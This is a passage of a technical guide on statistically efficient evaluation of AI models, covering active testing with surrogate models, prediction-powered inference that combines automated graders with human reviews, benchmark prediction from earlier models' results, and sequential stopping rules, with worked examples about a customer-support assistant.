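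Their rule for choosing that item, expected weighted disagreement, multiplies each possible answer's contribution to mutual information by the tested model's loss if that answer were correct. For the photograph that half the surrogate's versions call a shirt and half call a coat, mutual information is one bit whatever the tested model predicts. Under logarithmic loss in bits, the weighted score is 1 if the tested model gives shirt and coat equal probability, but 3.3 if it gives shirt 99%, because its loss would be very large if the photograph showed a coat.

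Using the surrogate's predictions as the estimate introduces bias, which LURE avoids. If the support company's surrogate predicts an average failure rate of 5%, the estimate is 5%, and the only way to correct an error is to improve the surrogate. If the surrogate can't represent the real pattern of failures, some error remains however many outputs people review.

In the 2022 experiments on image classifiers, active surrogate estimators were consistently more accurate than LURE. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues later compared them with an unbiased method that combines LURE with predictions from another model. On four datasets of numerical predictions, the surrogate estimators did better only in some cases with very few labels. They also provide no valid confidence interval without further assumptions about the surrogate.

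### Active testing of language models

The early methods retrained the surrogate as labels arrived, which takes a lot of compute if the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada and colleagues instead relied on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They put a few randomly chosen labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and left it unchanged from then on, so the surrogate has to process each item in the pool only once.

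The experiments used film reviews (positive or negative), sentences (subjective or objective), financial news (positive, neutral or negative) and forum posts (hate speech or not). The models tested were the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, each with and without examples in its prompt. The same two models, with examples, served as surrogates.

Across all these combinations and budgets of 1 to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error compared with uniform sampling was 32%. At that rate, 100 selected labels give about the same squared error as 147 random ones.

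The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test. The 7-billion-parameter Llama and Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 both worked well as surrogates for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Although the Llama models are older than Gemma, they also worked as surrogates for it.

Berrada and colleagues found that they could select useful items without the tested model's predictions by using the surrogate's own entropy as the score. An evaluator who has 10,000 stored prompts but can review only 300 answers could therefore choose the prompts first and generate only those 300 answers with the new model. This reduces computing but not the number of reviews, and it saves nothing for a company whose chatbot has already answered all the prompts.

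An active surrogate estimator works poorly with a fixed surrogate. New labels can't change the surrogate's predictions, so the estimate is the same after 400 labels as after one. Berrada and colleagues found this estimator significantly less accurate than LURE, except on hate speech with the larger Llama.

Gains were weaker on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects that isn't included in the 32% figure. Selection still beat uniform sampling in most cases, but not when the tested model was the larger Llama with examples in its prompt. The surrogates answered fewer MMLU questions correctly, so their predictions were less useful. Gemma was a particularly good surrogate for the Llama models, perhaps because models from different families make different mistakes.

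The failure on mislabelled film reviews, from the SST-2 dataset, occurred when the larger Llama was both the surrogate and the tested model. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the labels were wrong among the 45 reviews with a loss above 5, where the model had given the recorded label a probability below 0.7%. Removing these 45 reviews reduced the problem, and removing all 136 with a loss above 3 solved it. Those 136 made up only 1.4% of the pool, and 67% of them had wrong labels. The smaller surrogate had worked well even with the wrong labels included. An evaluator can't apply this filter while still collecting labels, because calculating the loss requires the label.

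The 32% may not carry over to reviews of chatbot answers. Every task was classification with at most four possible answers, and nobody had to judge a paragraph of text. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models. The experiments also estimated average logarithmic loss instead of a failure rate. A few confident errors can account for much of that loss, so finding them probably helps more than it would with pass/fail verdicts.

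### Answers in free text

Token entropy is a worse signal for free text than for labels because there are many ways to phrase the same answer. A model may be unsure whether to write "five days" or "within 5 days" without being at all unsure about the refund policy. Semantic entropy measures only the uncertainty about meaning. The evaluator has a model answer the same prompt several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

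$$-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose that seven of ten answers promise a refund within five days and three promise it within two weeks, all in different words. Counting each wording as a separate answer gives 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten answers. Counting meanings gives 0.9 bits.

Semantic entropy also misses consistent errors, because it is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times. It misses some occasional errors too. If a model gives a different answer one time in twenty, all ten samples will agree about 60% of the time. Generating the samples takes extra computing, and grouping open-ended answers requires another model or a person to decide which are equivalent.

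*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* samples ten answers per question from a surrogate that is smaller than the model under test. Questions whose answers have zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest are split by entropy into four strata of equal size. The method estimates how much the verdicts vary in each stratum from the average share of answers in the largest group. It then assigns reviews using its cautious version of Neyman allocation.

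The savings averaged 22.9% of the labels. In one test, GPT-5.4 nano was the surrogate for the larger GPT-5.4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With 22 labels, the method matched the accuracy of 30 random labels. These models are much newer than Llama 2. They wrote out their answers in full, but software reduced each answer to an option it could check against a key, so grouping by meaning amounted to counting identical options. Semantic entropy seems most useful where wording varies most, but these experiments don't test it there.

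A model's uncertainty is hard to compare between multiple-choice questions because each question has its own options. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues address this by having GPT-4o turn the option that the model considers second most likely into a statement. The model then judges whether the statement is true or false, so every item has the same two possible answers. They used LURE to estimate the error on two medical datasets and one dataset of school science questions. The table gives the squared error of these estimates for several selection rules, averaged over ten runs and a range of budgets, as a multiple of the squared error with uniform sampling.

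| Selection rule | PubMedQA (medical research) | MedQA (medical exams) | ARC (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's own entropy | 4.50 | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| Cross-entropy with a surrogate | 1.25 | 0.84 | 2.17 |
| Cross-entropy with even odds | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from a surrogate | 34 | 259 | 12 |

The most successful rule replaces the surrogate's probabilities with even odds for true and false. The printed formula, $-\tfrac12(\log p_{\text{true}}+\log p_{\text{false}})$, gives a score of 0.69 when the model is undecided and 2.3 when it is 99% sure, so it gives more weight to confident judgments. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which statements on which the model is deceptively confident get less weight. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the best results came from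 reviewing confident judgments more often.

That would make sense under logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident errors most. The score also never falls below 0.69, so no item has a tiny chance of selection. By contrast, Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, drops to zero when the models agree, and the resulting weights probably explain the enormous errors in the last row.

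The average improvement of about 40% for the best rule is less certain, because an average of ten squared errors has a standard error of about 45% of its value if the errors of single runs are normally distributed. Turning questions into statements also changes the model's task. Llama 3.1 8B answered 59% of the MedQA questions correctly but judged 64% of the statements correctly, so an accurate error rate for the statements doesn't apply to the questions.

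*Select, Label, Evaluate* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, tested eight selection strategies on 18 language datasets and found that overall they performed about as well as random selection. Most of the datasets were for classification, but two were for writing summaries, which software scored by their overlap with a reference summary. The strategies included selecting texts by the entropy of a surrogate, selecting different kinds of text, and a new strategy that scores each text by how much the parts of a small neural network differ in which words they attend to. The new strategy was often slightly more accurate than random selection when there were few labels.

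Purificato and colleagues report label savings of up to 95%, but this figure compares stopping after 50 labels with using a full budget of 1,000. It doesn't show how many labels on randomly chosen items would have given the same accuracy. Their procedure also adds the highest-scoring items at each step instead of drawing them at random, so importance weights can't remove the selection bias.

They reject LURE because, by their calculation, it would give an accuracy of 172% for a model that gets everything right. That calculation keeps each item's chance of selection constant across draws, even though the pool shrinks from 500 items to 51. With the correct chances for uniform sampling, every weight is 1 and LURE's estimate is exactly 100%.

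### Results of earlier models

When dozens of models have already taken a test, their results show which questions models tend to get right or wrong together. If nearly every model that gets question 12 right also gets questions 40 and 73 right, an evaluator can ask a new model question 12 and use the result to predict whether it would get the other two right. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to choose 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions. Scores estimated from those 100 questions were on average within two percentage points of the full result. However, *tinyBenchmarks* warned that grouping questions by earlier models' right and wrong answers could be unreliable.

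Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods for predicting benchmark scores from fewer data. They used 19 benchmarks, with full results from at least 84 models on each. In one experiment, they treated a random three quarters of the models as the earlier ones and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, the earlier models were the worst half and the new ones were the top 30%. The second experiment is closer to what developers do when they test a model they hope is better than its predecessors.

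The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models better than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Average of 100 random questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 50 random questions, then regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets of 50, then regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Combined method from *tinyBenchmarks*, 50 questions | 3.3 | 4.7 |
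| 50 random questions, corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar models, most of the improvement came from the regression, which predicts a model's full score from its answers to the 50 questions. Searching 10,000 random sets for the best questions added little. The combined method from *tinyBenchmarks*, which groups questions and uses item response theory (a statistical model of question difficulty and model ability), did no better than regression on a random set of questions.

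Regression nearly tripled the error for models better than those it was fitted on. It predicted the full score from answers to the 50 questions using a relationship fitted only on weaker models, and a strong model gets questions right that none of them could answer.

The method in the last row was more robust. It predicts the new model's result on each question from the earlier models' results, then uses the 50 observed answers to correct the average prediction. With more questions, the estimate approaches the true score even if the predictions are poor. It beat the plain random average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new models were better, but by only 13% on average, and the advantage shrank to 2% with 200 questions.

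Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a plain average of twice as many random questions beats every other method, even for similar models. Their averaged results support this only when the new models are better. For similar models, regression on 50 questions had a smaller error than a plain average of 100.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) uses a more flexible form of regression than earlier work and chooses questions that predict the full score well without duplicating one another. This reduced prediction errors on a range of benchmarks, except when there was very little data to learn from.

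*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) argues for random samples with known selection probabilities instead. It cites a 2026 finding by Yauney and colleagues that ranking two similar models consistently takes so many questions that random selection is competitive anyway. It also shows the effect of ignoring how a sample was selected, using PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models in which users rated every response from 1 to 100. The paper drew samples in which responses users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analysed them as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

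Most of these methods save model runs, not human labels. A multiple-choice benchmark already has an answer key, so asking a model 100 questions instead of 14,000 reduces only computation. That can still be worthwhile, as Zhang and colleagues cite an evaluation of a single model that took 4,200 hours of processor time. Berrada and colleagues similarly used surrogates and known labels to choose which items to run through the tested model. They did better than random selection on three of four datasets and about equally well on the fourth.

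If the answers need human judgment, people must already have judged the earlier models' answers too. For 84 earlier models and 1,000 prompts, at two minutes per review, that would take 2,800 hours. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes the requirement by learning from incomplete collections in which different models may have answered different questions, but it still aims to reduce the number of queries to a model. These methods could reduce human work for a team that has people review the same prompts at every release, because the old verdicts would already exist. But such a team would have far fewer than 84 earlier versions to learn from, and a clearly improved new version would create the conditions in which regression did worst.

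## Combining automated graders with selected human checks

An automated grader could score all 10,000 of the support assistant's answers for much less than human reviewers would cost, but the average score would include the grader's mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and three co-authors in *Science* in 2023, keeps the automated scores and uses human reviews to estimate and remove the grader's average error. A company using it must decide what share of the answers people should review, and whether to concentrate those reviews where the grader's scores are least certain.

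### Removing the grader's average error

Suppose the grader gives each answer a probability of failure, and these probabilities average 9.0% over the pool. People review 300 answers chosen uniformly at random and fail 24 of them, or 8.0%. The grader's average for the same 300 answers is 9.3%, which is 1.3 points too high. Subtracting 1.3 points from the pool average gives an estimate of 7.7%. This is lower than the reviewers' 8.0% because the grader's scores suggest that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of bad answers than the pool.

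Let $H$ be the reviewer's verdict (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) and $G$ the grader's score. With $N$ graded answers and $n$ reviews, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i - G_i).$$

If the grader is too harsh, the first term rises and the second falls by the same amount on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the grader is, and the grader's quality affects only the precision. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the variance is about $\text{Var}(H-G)/n$, compared with $\text{Var}(H)/n$ for a plain average of the reviews. A grader that flagged 7.6% of answers at random would give twice the variance of the plain average, raising the standard error for 300 reviews from 1.5 to 2.2 points. The confidence interval would widen to match, so it would still contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

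An automated grader's error does no harm if it is the same for every answer, because the correction removes it. In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether solutions to mathematics problems contained a mistake. When the model reasoned for longer, its verdicts followed the correct ones more closely but did not generally become less biased. The closer match still helps prediction-powered inference, which corrects the bias anyway.

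### What share of answers people should review

Grading costs something too, so grading everything may not be the best use of a budget. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a budget between grades and reviews when there are always more outputs to grade. They use an estimator from *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024). The grader scores every output as it arrives, and a random draw decides whether a person reviews it as well:

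$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[G_t + (H_t-G_t)\frac{\xi_t}{\pi_t}\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of graded outputs, $\pi_t$ is the probability that a person reviews output $t$, and $\xi_t$ is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. An unreviewed output contributes its automated grade. A reviewed output contributes its grade plus a correction, which is the human score $H_t$ minus the grade, multiplied by the importance weight $1/\pi_t$. Since $\xi_t/\pi_t$ averages 1, the grades cancel on average and leave $H_t$.

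The simplest policy gives every output the same chance of review, $p$. Let $V$ be the variance of the reviewers' verdicts, $M$ the grader's mean squared error, and $r$ the cost of a grade as a fraction of the cost of a review. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(V - M + \frac{M}{p}\right),$$

and a budget worth $B$ reviews covers $T = B/(p+r)$ outputs. Raising $p$ makes each output more informative but leaves money for fewer of them. The best balance is

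$$p = \sqrt{\frac{rM}{V-M}},$$

provided that $M$ is less than $V/(1+r)$. If the grader is worse than that, the company should do without it and spend the whole budget on reviews.

Suppose a grade costs the support company 1% of a review and the grader's mean squared error is 0.04. The variance of the verdicts is 0.0702, as before, so

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.04}{0.0302}} \approx 0.115.$$

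With a budget worth 300 reviews, the company runs the automated grader on about 2,400 answers and has people review about 276 of them. This gives a standard error of 1.26 points. Uniform sampling without a grader would give 1.53 points with 300 reviews and would need about 446 reviews to reach 1.26. Grading all 10,000 answers would use a third of the budget, leaving 200 reviews and a standard error of about 1.4 points.

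A grader has to be fairly good to reach a mean squared error of 0.04. A grader that could only tell easy questions from hard ones, and gave every easy answer a 2% chance of failure and every hard answer a 30% chance, would have a mean squared error of 0.058. The standard error would then be 1.45 points.

If the grader returns only "pass" or "fail", its mean squared error is the share of answers it gets wrong. A grader that is wrong on 7% of answers saves the company nothing, because 0.07 is just above the limit of $0.0702/1.01 \approx 0.0695$. Failures are so rare that a grader that passed every answer without reading it would be wrong on only 7.6%.

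Such a grader can still help if the company gives its grades less weight. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, called PPI++, multiplies every grade by a number $\lambda$ before using it. When grades are plentiful, the best choice is $\lambda = \text{Cov}(H,G)/\text{Var}(G)$, and the variance is then $1-\rho^2$ times that of a plain average of human verdicts, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human verdicts $H$ and the grades $G$. Suppose the grader's 700 mistakes in the pool are 350 missed failures and 350 false alarms. It flags 760 answers, 410 of them correctly, and $\rho$ is about 0.5. Halving the weight of its grades cuts the variance by about 25% if grading is free, so 225 reviews give about the same precision as 300 without the grader. However, the company has to estimate $\lambda$ from its reviews, which can add substantial uncertainty when there are few of them,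 according to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*.

### How much a grader can save

Even with free grading and perfect tuning, an automated grader reduces the number of human reviews needed by at most a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between its scores and human scores. Halving the number of reviews requires a correlation of 0.71, and cutting it by 90% requires 0.95.

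Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, showed that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. The support assistant example shows why this holds for a pass/fail grader. The assistant fails on 760 answers, so a grader that is no more accurate makes at least 760 mistakes. A grader that misses every failure could reach that number without any false alarms. Each failure it catches means one fewer miss, so it must raise at least one false alarm to replace it, and at least half of the answers it flags are therefore good. In the best case, it catches all 760 failures and raises 760 false alarms, which gives a $\rho^2$ of 0.46 and means the company needs 162 reviews instead of 300. If failures were rarer, the reduction would come closer to one half but never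 reach it.

Judging an answer can be easier than writing one, so a grader may be more accurate than the model it grades. But a developer testing its best model often has no stronger model to use as the grader.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* measured how often automated graders reduce the number of human labels needed in practice. Eight language models each judged the other seven models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, giving 56 pairs of grader and graded model. The benchmark's answer key stood in for human reviewers. The paper uses a different correction, which starts by estimating how often the grader accepts right answers ($s$) and wrong answers ($\alpha$). It then uses these rates to convert the share of all answers the grader accepts ($q$) into an estimated accuracy of $(q-\alpha)/(s-\alpha)$.

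Only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer labels than uniform sampling, even assuming that grading is free and that finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate the grader takes no extra labels. None did on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. The largest reduction was 31%, with GPT-5.5 grading a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. When the paper included the price of running the graders, each of the six pairings saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from 9 cents to $21.55 across the pairings.

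Graders that agreed closely with the answer key didn't always reduce the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it required four times as many labels as uniform sampling. GPT-5.5 got 81% of the questions right, so a grader that accepted nearly every answer would also have agreed with the key most of the time.

This poor result is partly due to the correction method, which uses the labels only to calibrate the grader and ignores their direct evidence of the model's accuracy. The published figures for Claude Sonnet 5 grading GPT-5.5 imply that tuned prediction-powered inference would have saved roughly 10% to 20% of the labels instead of quadrupling the number needed. The saving is modest, but a poor grader does much less damage if the evaluator can reduce its weight.

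### Reviewing the answers the grader is unsure about

In active statistical inference, the chance of review varies from one output to the next. Zrnic and Candès showed that the best chance is proportional to

$$\sqrt{E\big[(H-G)^2 \mid \text{output}\big]}.$$

This is the square-root rule for sampling by expected loss, with the grader's error in place of the loss. If the grader gives a probability of failure $g$ and its probabilities are right, the expected squared error is $g(1-g)$. People are then most likely to check answers with a 50% chance of failing, and are as likely to check an answer with a 5% chance as one with a 95% chance. If the estimate didn't use a grader, the square-root rule would make the answer with a 95% chance more than four times as likely to be checked as the other. Active statistical inference can therefore give a more precise estimate of the failure rate while showing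 engineers fewer failures.

Angelopoulos and colleagues added costs to this rule. Writing $u$ for the grader's expected squared error on an output, they set the chance of review to

$$\pi = \min\left(\gamma\sqrt{u},\,1\right).$$

If no output reaches the upper limit of 1, $\gamma$ is $\sqrt{r/(V-M)}$. Otherwise, people review every output above some level of uncertainty, and a numerical search finds the best level.

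Suppose the support company's grader has a mean squared error of 0.015 on easy answers and 0.14 on hard ones, which still averages 0.04. People should review 7% of the easy answers and 21.5% of the hard ones. This lowers the standard error from 1.26 points, with a constant review rate, to 1.10 for the same budget. But Neyman allocation between easy and hard answers already gave about 1.2 points with no grader, so a company that knows where its verdicts vary most can get much of the benefit without one.

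The gain depends on the grader being much more reliable on some outputs than on others. If $u$ is the same for every output, the rule selects them all at the same rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this limits the gain for pass/fail verdicts in particular. There is little variation in the grader's errors to exploit if it is rarely wrong or if it is bad at everything.

The main test estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, using 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt. The "strong rater" was an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which judged each pair of answers ten times, and its majority verdict stood in for a human one. The cheap grader was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, trained on comparisons of other models to predict Gemini's verdicts. For a typical error of 5 percentage points, uncertainty-guided checking needed about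 40% of the budget that the strong rater would have needed alone.

Five points is a loose target, and 100 or fewer strong verdicts would be enough to reach it without a grader. Angelopoulos and colleagues also took the checking rates from comparisons of other models, and drew the same comparisons more than once so that they never ran out of outputs to grade. When they instead set the rates by sending the first 200 outputs to the strong rater, the improvement was smaller.

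Most of the saving seems to have come from the grader rather than from choosing what to check, since varying the rate of human checks was only slightly better than keeping it constant. The advantage of varying it grew when the researchers kept only the comparisons in the top and bottom quarters of grader confidence, but real traffic also includes the comparisons in between.

They also used a dataset in which people had judged whether a system's answers to questions were correct and supported by a cited document. Using T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, as the grader improved the estimates, but varying the rate of human checks again added little over a constant rate. The researchers then calculated how well the checking rule would have done if it had used the grader's true error on every item instead of its uncertainty. On several datasets where the real rule gained little, this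 one did far better. The grader's errors on those datasets varied between items, but its uncertainty predicted them poorly.

The automated grader's confident mistakes are again the main danger, because people rarely review them and each one they do review carries a large weight. Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by averaging the uncertainty-based review rate with a constant one.

### When varying the rate beats keeping it constant

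An equal mix may still rely too much on the grader's uncertainty. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) ran Zrnic and Candès's code on the same post-election survey with different mixes. A constant rate gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the equal mix. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, the constant rate's intervals were about as narrow as the equal mix's and often narrower.

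Sfyraki and Wang also derived an error bound that holds at every point up to a planned end, much as an anytime-valid method requires. They proved that a learning algorithm designed to minimize this bound settles on the highest constant rate the budget allows. However, the algorithm has to choose each rate before seeing the output, so the proof can't explain why using the output failed to help in the experiments. An evaluator can also let the data determine the mix of uncertainty-based and uniform sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) does this without changing the expected number of labels.

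Ashouritaklimi and colleagues had better results from varying the rate. Their method, prediction-powered active testing, adds a grader's correction to the LURE estimator. It replaces each loss $\ell_i$ with

$$\ell_i - \lambda(\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R),$$

where $\tilde\ell_i$ is the loss the output would have if the grader's label were correct, and $\tilde R$ is the average of these over the pool. The adjustments add up to zero over the whole pool, so with a fixed $\lambda$ the estimate stays unbiased. The selection rule favors outputs whose adjusted loss is likely to be far from zero.

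This method had a lower median error than uniform sampling on four datasets of numerical predictions and two of images, except on Tiny-ImageNet when the grader's correction had full weight ($\lambda=1$), where the two matched. It also did better than applying the same kind of correction to randomly chosen items, which corresponds to a constant checking rate, on all four datasets in that comparison. None of these tests involved language models, and the grader was a strong model with substantial knowledge of the task.

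In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose each output for human review from all those not yet reviewed. Zrnic and Candès's sequential procedure instead takes outputs in a fixed order and can't return to one it has skipped. Pro-active inference also retrains the grader after each human verdict, if the grader can be retrained. Wu and colleagues tested the method on datasets with known answers, including the stored results of about 2,200 language models on each of two collections of benchmarks.

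The method needed fewer labels than the sequential procedure in most settings, but it beat a constant checking rate on only four of seven datasets. It did better than the constant rate on income predictions, protein structures and both benchmark collections, and worse on malware, chemical compounds tested against HIV and a survey about online scams.

The grader could learn from new labels on six of the seven datasets, and this learning explains the results better than the selection does. On the three datasets where pro-active inference lost, the first update tended to make the grader's predictions worse. When Wu and colleagues stopped the grader from updating in their method and left the constant-rate method unchanged, all three losses became wins. On the income data and the benchmarks, where updating improved the predictions, stopping it turned the wins into losses. Only the protein dataset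 allowed no updating for either method, so learning can't have affected the comparison there, and pro-active inference won at every budget.

Wu and colleagues also report that their method beat uniform sampling on five of the seven datasets. However, their version of uniform sampling divides by the planned number of labels instead of the actual number. For a language model that answers 60% of questions correctly, this makes the variance 2.5 times that of an ordinary average, so the comparison favors their method.

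An evaluator with several graders can improve the estimate without choosing which outputs people see. In one experiment, Cowen-Breen and colleagues started with 250 human verdicts on GPT-4 against Claude 2.1 and spent an additional budget on grades from two Gemini models, one cheap and one expensive. Their method uses the verdicts to learn how closely each grader follows people and the other graders, then decides how many outputs each grader should score, alone or together. With a small budget it relied on the cheap grader, and with a large one it used both. It was more accurate at every budget than using either grader alone or always using both. The expensive grader alone was never the best option, because it followed human preferences no more closely than the cheap one.

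*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines several graders with selective human checks. For each output, the method selects which graders to run and sets the probability that a person checks the result. It bases this probability on a separate model of the graders' errors, not on their stated confidence. The researchers compared 15 methods across 47 combinations of dataset, grading cost and budget. The table shows how much narrower the confidence intervals were, on average, than those from uniform sampling with the same budget.

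| Method | Chance of a human check | Cheap grader | Expensive grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | Constant | 5.3% wider | 4.6% narrower |
| The same, tuned (PPI++) | Constant | 4.6% narrower | 8.0% narrower |
| The same, corrected within strata | Uniform within each stratum | 4.7% narrower | 10.8% narrower |
| Active statistical inference | By the grader's uncertainty | 4.3% narrower | 12.8% narrower |
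| Brawand and colleagues, one grader | By predicted error | 9.2% narrower | 14.9% narrower |
| Brawand and colleagues, both graders | By predicted error | 20.2% narrower with both | 20.2% narrower with both |

Varying the rate helped here with both graders. But with the cheap one, tuning the correction and keeping the rate constant did as well as active statistical inference. With the expensive one, using strata achieved most of the same gain. An interval 14.9% narrower corresponds to roughly 28% fewer labels, compared with about 15% fewer for the tuned constant rate. But Brawand and colleagues' method also needs labels to train its model of the graders' errors, and these don't count toward the budget. The data also weren't new human reviews. In the test closest to AI evaluation, the graders had to detect laboratory values that software had deliberately altered in patients' records.

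The evidence favors starting with a constant rate and a tuned correction, and varying the rate only if past reviews show that the evaluator can predict where the grader goes wrong. A constant rate is also safer when failures are very rare. Wu and colleagues excluded an eighth dataset of 142,404 card payments, 223 of them fraudulent, from their comparisons because the confidence intervals were unreliable. With 2.5% of the payments labelled, nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate 92% of the time with a constant rate, 82% with Zrnic and Candès's sequential procedure, 65% with pro-active inference and 63% with prediction-powered active testing. The initial model had put the chance of fraud below 1% for 39 of the 223 fraudulent payments. Wu and colleagues suspect that many samples missed these payments, which would make both the estimate and its calculated standard error too low.

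## Deciding when enough outputs have been reviewed

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of reviews before seeing any verdicts. In practice, reviews come in over days or weeks, and a team that watches the running total will want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. Stopping that way makes wrong conclusions more common, unless the team uses a method designed for it.

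### How repeated checking causes false alarms

Suppose the support company has told its customers that 5% of the assistant's answers fail, and wants to test this claim, which is the null hypothesis. If the claim is true, a single test at the 5% significance level still has a 5% chance of rejecting it, which would be a false alarm. If the company tests after every 60 reviews and stops at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

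Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the standard figures for repeated testing at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with five evenly spaced looks and 19% with ten. Five independent tests would give 23%, but the chance is lower here because each look reuses the earlier verdicts. Somebody who keeps looking forever will eventually get a significant result even if the null hypothesis is true.

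| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm if each look uses the 5% level | Level each look should use to keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Stopping when the confidence interval is narrow enough can produce badly wrong estimates when failures are rare, even though the rule seems safer because it doesn't favor any particular result. The usual formula gives an interval of zero width if the reviewers have found no failures. With a true failure rate of 7.6%, the first ten answers contain no failures 45% of the time, so a company that started checking the interval after ten reviews would often stop there and report a failure rate of 0%. Even if it waited for 30 reviews, this would happen 9% of the time.

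### Planning the looks in advance

Pocock's remedy is a group-sequential design, in which the evaluator decides beforehand how many times to look and uses the stricter level in the last column of the table at every look. With five looks, the interval extends 2.41 standard errors to either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. If the support company does all 300 reviews in five batches of 60, its final interval extends 3.7 points to either side instead of 3.0. It would need about 455 reviews to get back to 3.0.

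One of Pocock's examples is a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if the researchers had planned five looks at the data. At the last look, the difference in response rates had a p-value of about 0.04. That would have been significant in a single test, but five looks require a p-value below 0.0158, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

The evaluator can also divide the 5% unevenly between the looks. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes two common ways to do this. Peto's bounds require a p-value below 0.001 at the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming bounds also start very strict, then relax to about 0.04. Both make it harder to stop early but change the final test little. The lymphoma result would have been significant under Peto's bounds, which is why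 researchers have to choose the bounds before they see the data. If they can't fix the timing of the looks, they can use an alpha-spending function, which sets each threshold according to how much of the planned data has arrived.

A study can also stop for futility, when a significant result has become unlikely. Ciolino and colleagues point out that this doesn't increase false alarms, but it does make the study more likely to miss a real effect.

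All these thresholds assume that averages are roughly normally distributed. After 60 reviews, the support company would expect only four or five failures, which is too few for the normal approximation to be accurate, so its first look should come later.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's approach to AI benchmarks. It used stored answers from 206 models that handle both images and text, on six datasets with about 14,400 questions in total. Testing started with 600 questions and continued in batches of 100 until it met a stopping rule. Stopping once the interval reached 2.5 points to either side of the score took 20% of the questions. An interval of 2 points to either side took about 30%, and 1.5 points took about half.

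These savings are relative to running the whole benchmark, so they come mostly from accepting a less precise score. An evaluator who wanted a precision of 2.5 points could have used a fixed random sample, and Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed-size analysis gets more precision from each question. Sequential testing helps more when some results become clear early. When Arviv and colleagues also discarded models that scored below 60 points, they used 30% of the questions instead of 50%, because they could stop testing 86 weak models early.

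The same was true across 1,000 pairs of models. If the scores differed by more than 2 points, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the questions. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. The method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, but it could use up to twelve times as many questions.

In these experiments, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, extracted the scores, and no people judged the answers. Arviv and colleagues suggest using the method for human annotation too, but leave combining it with item-selection rules for future work.

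### Testing after every review

A group-sequential design allows only the planned looks. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, allows a look after every observation, but the evaluator has to name two specific possibilities. After $t$ reviews, the test statistic is

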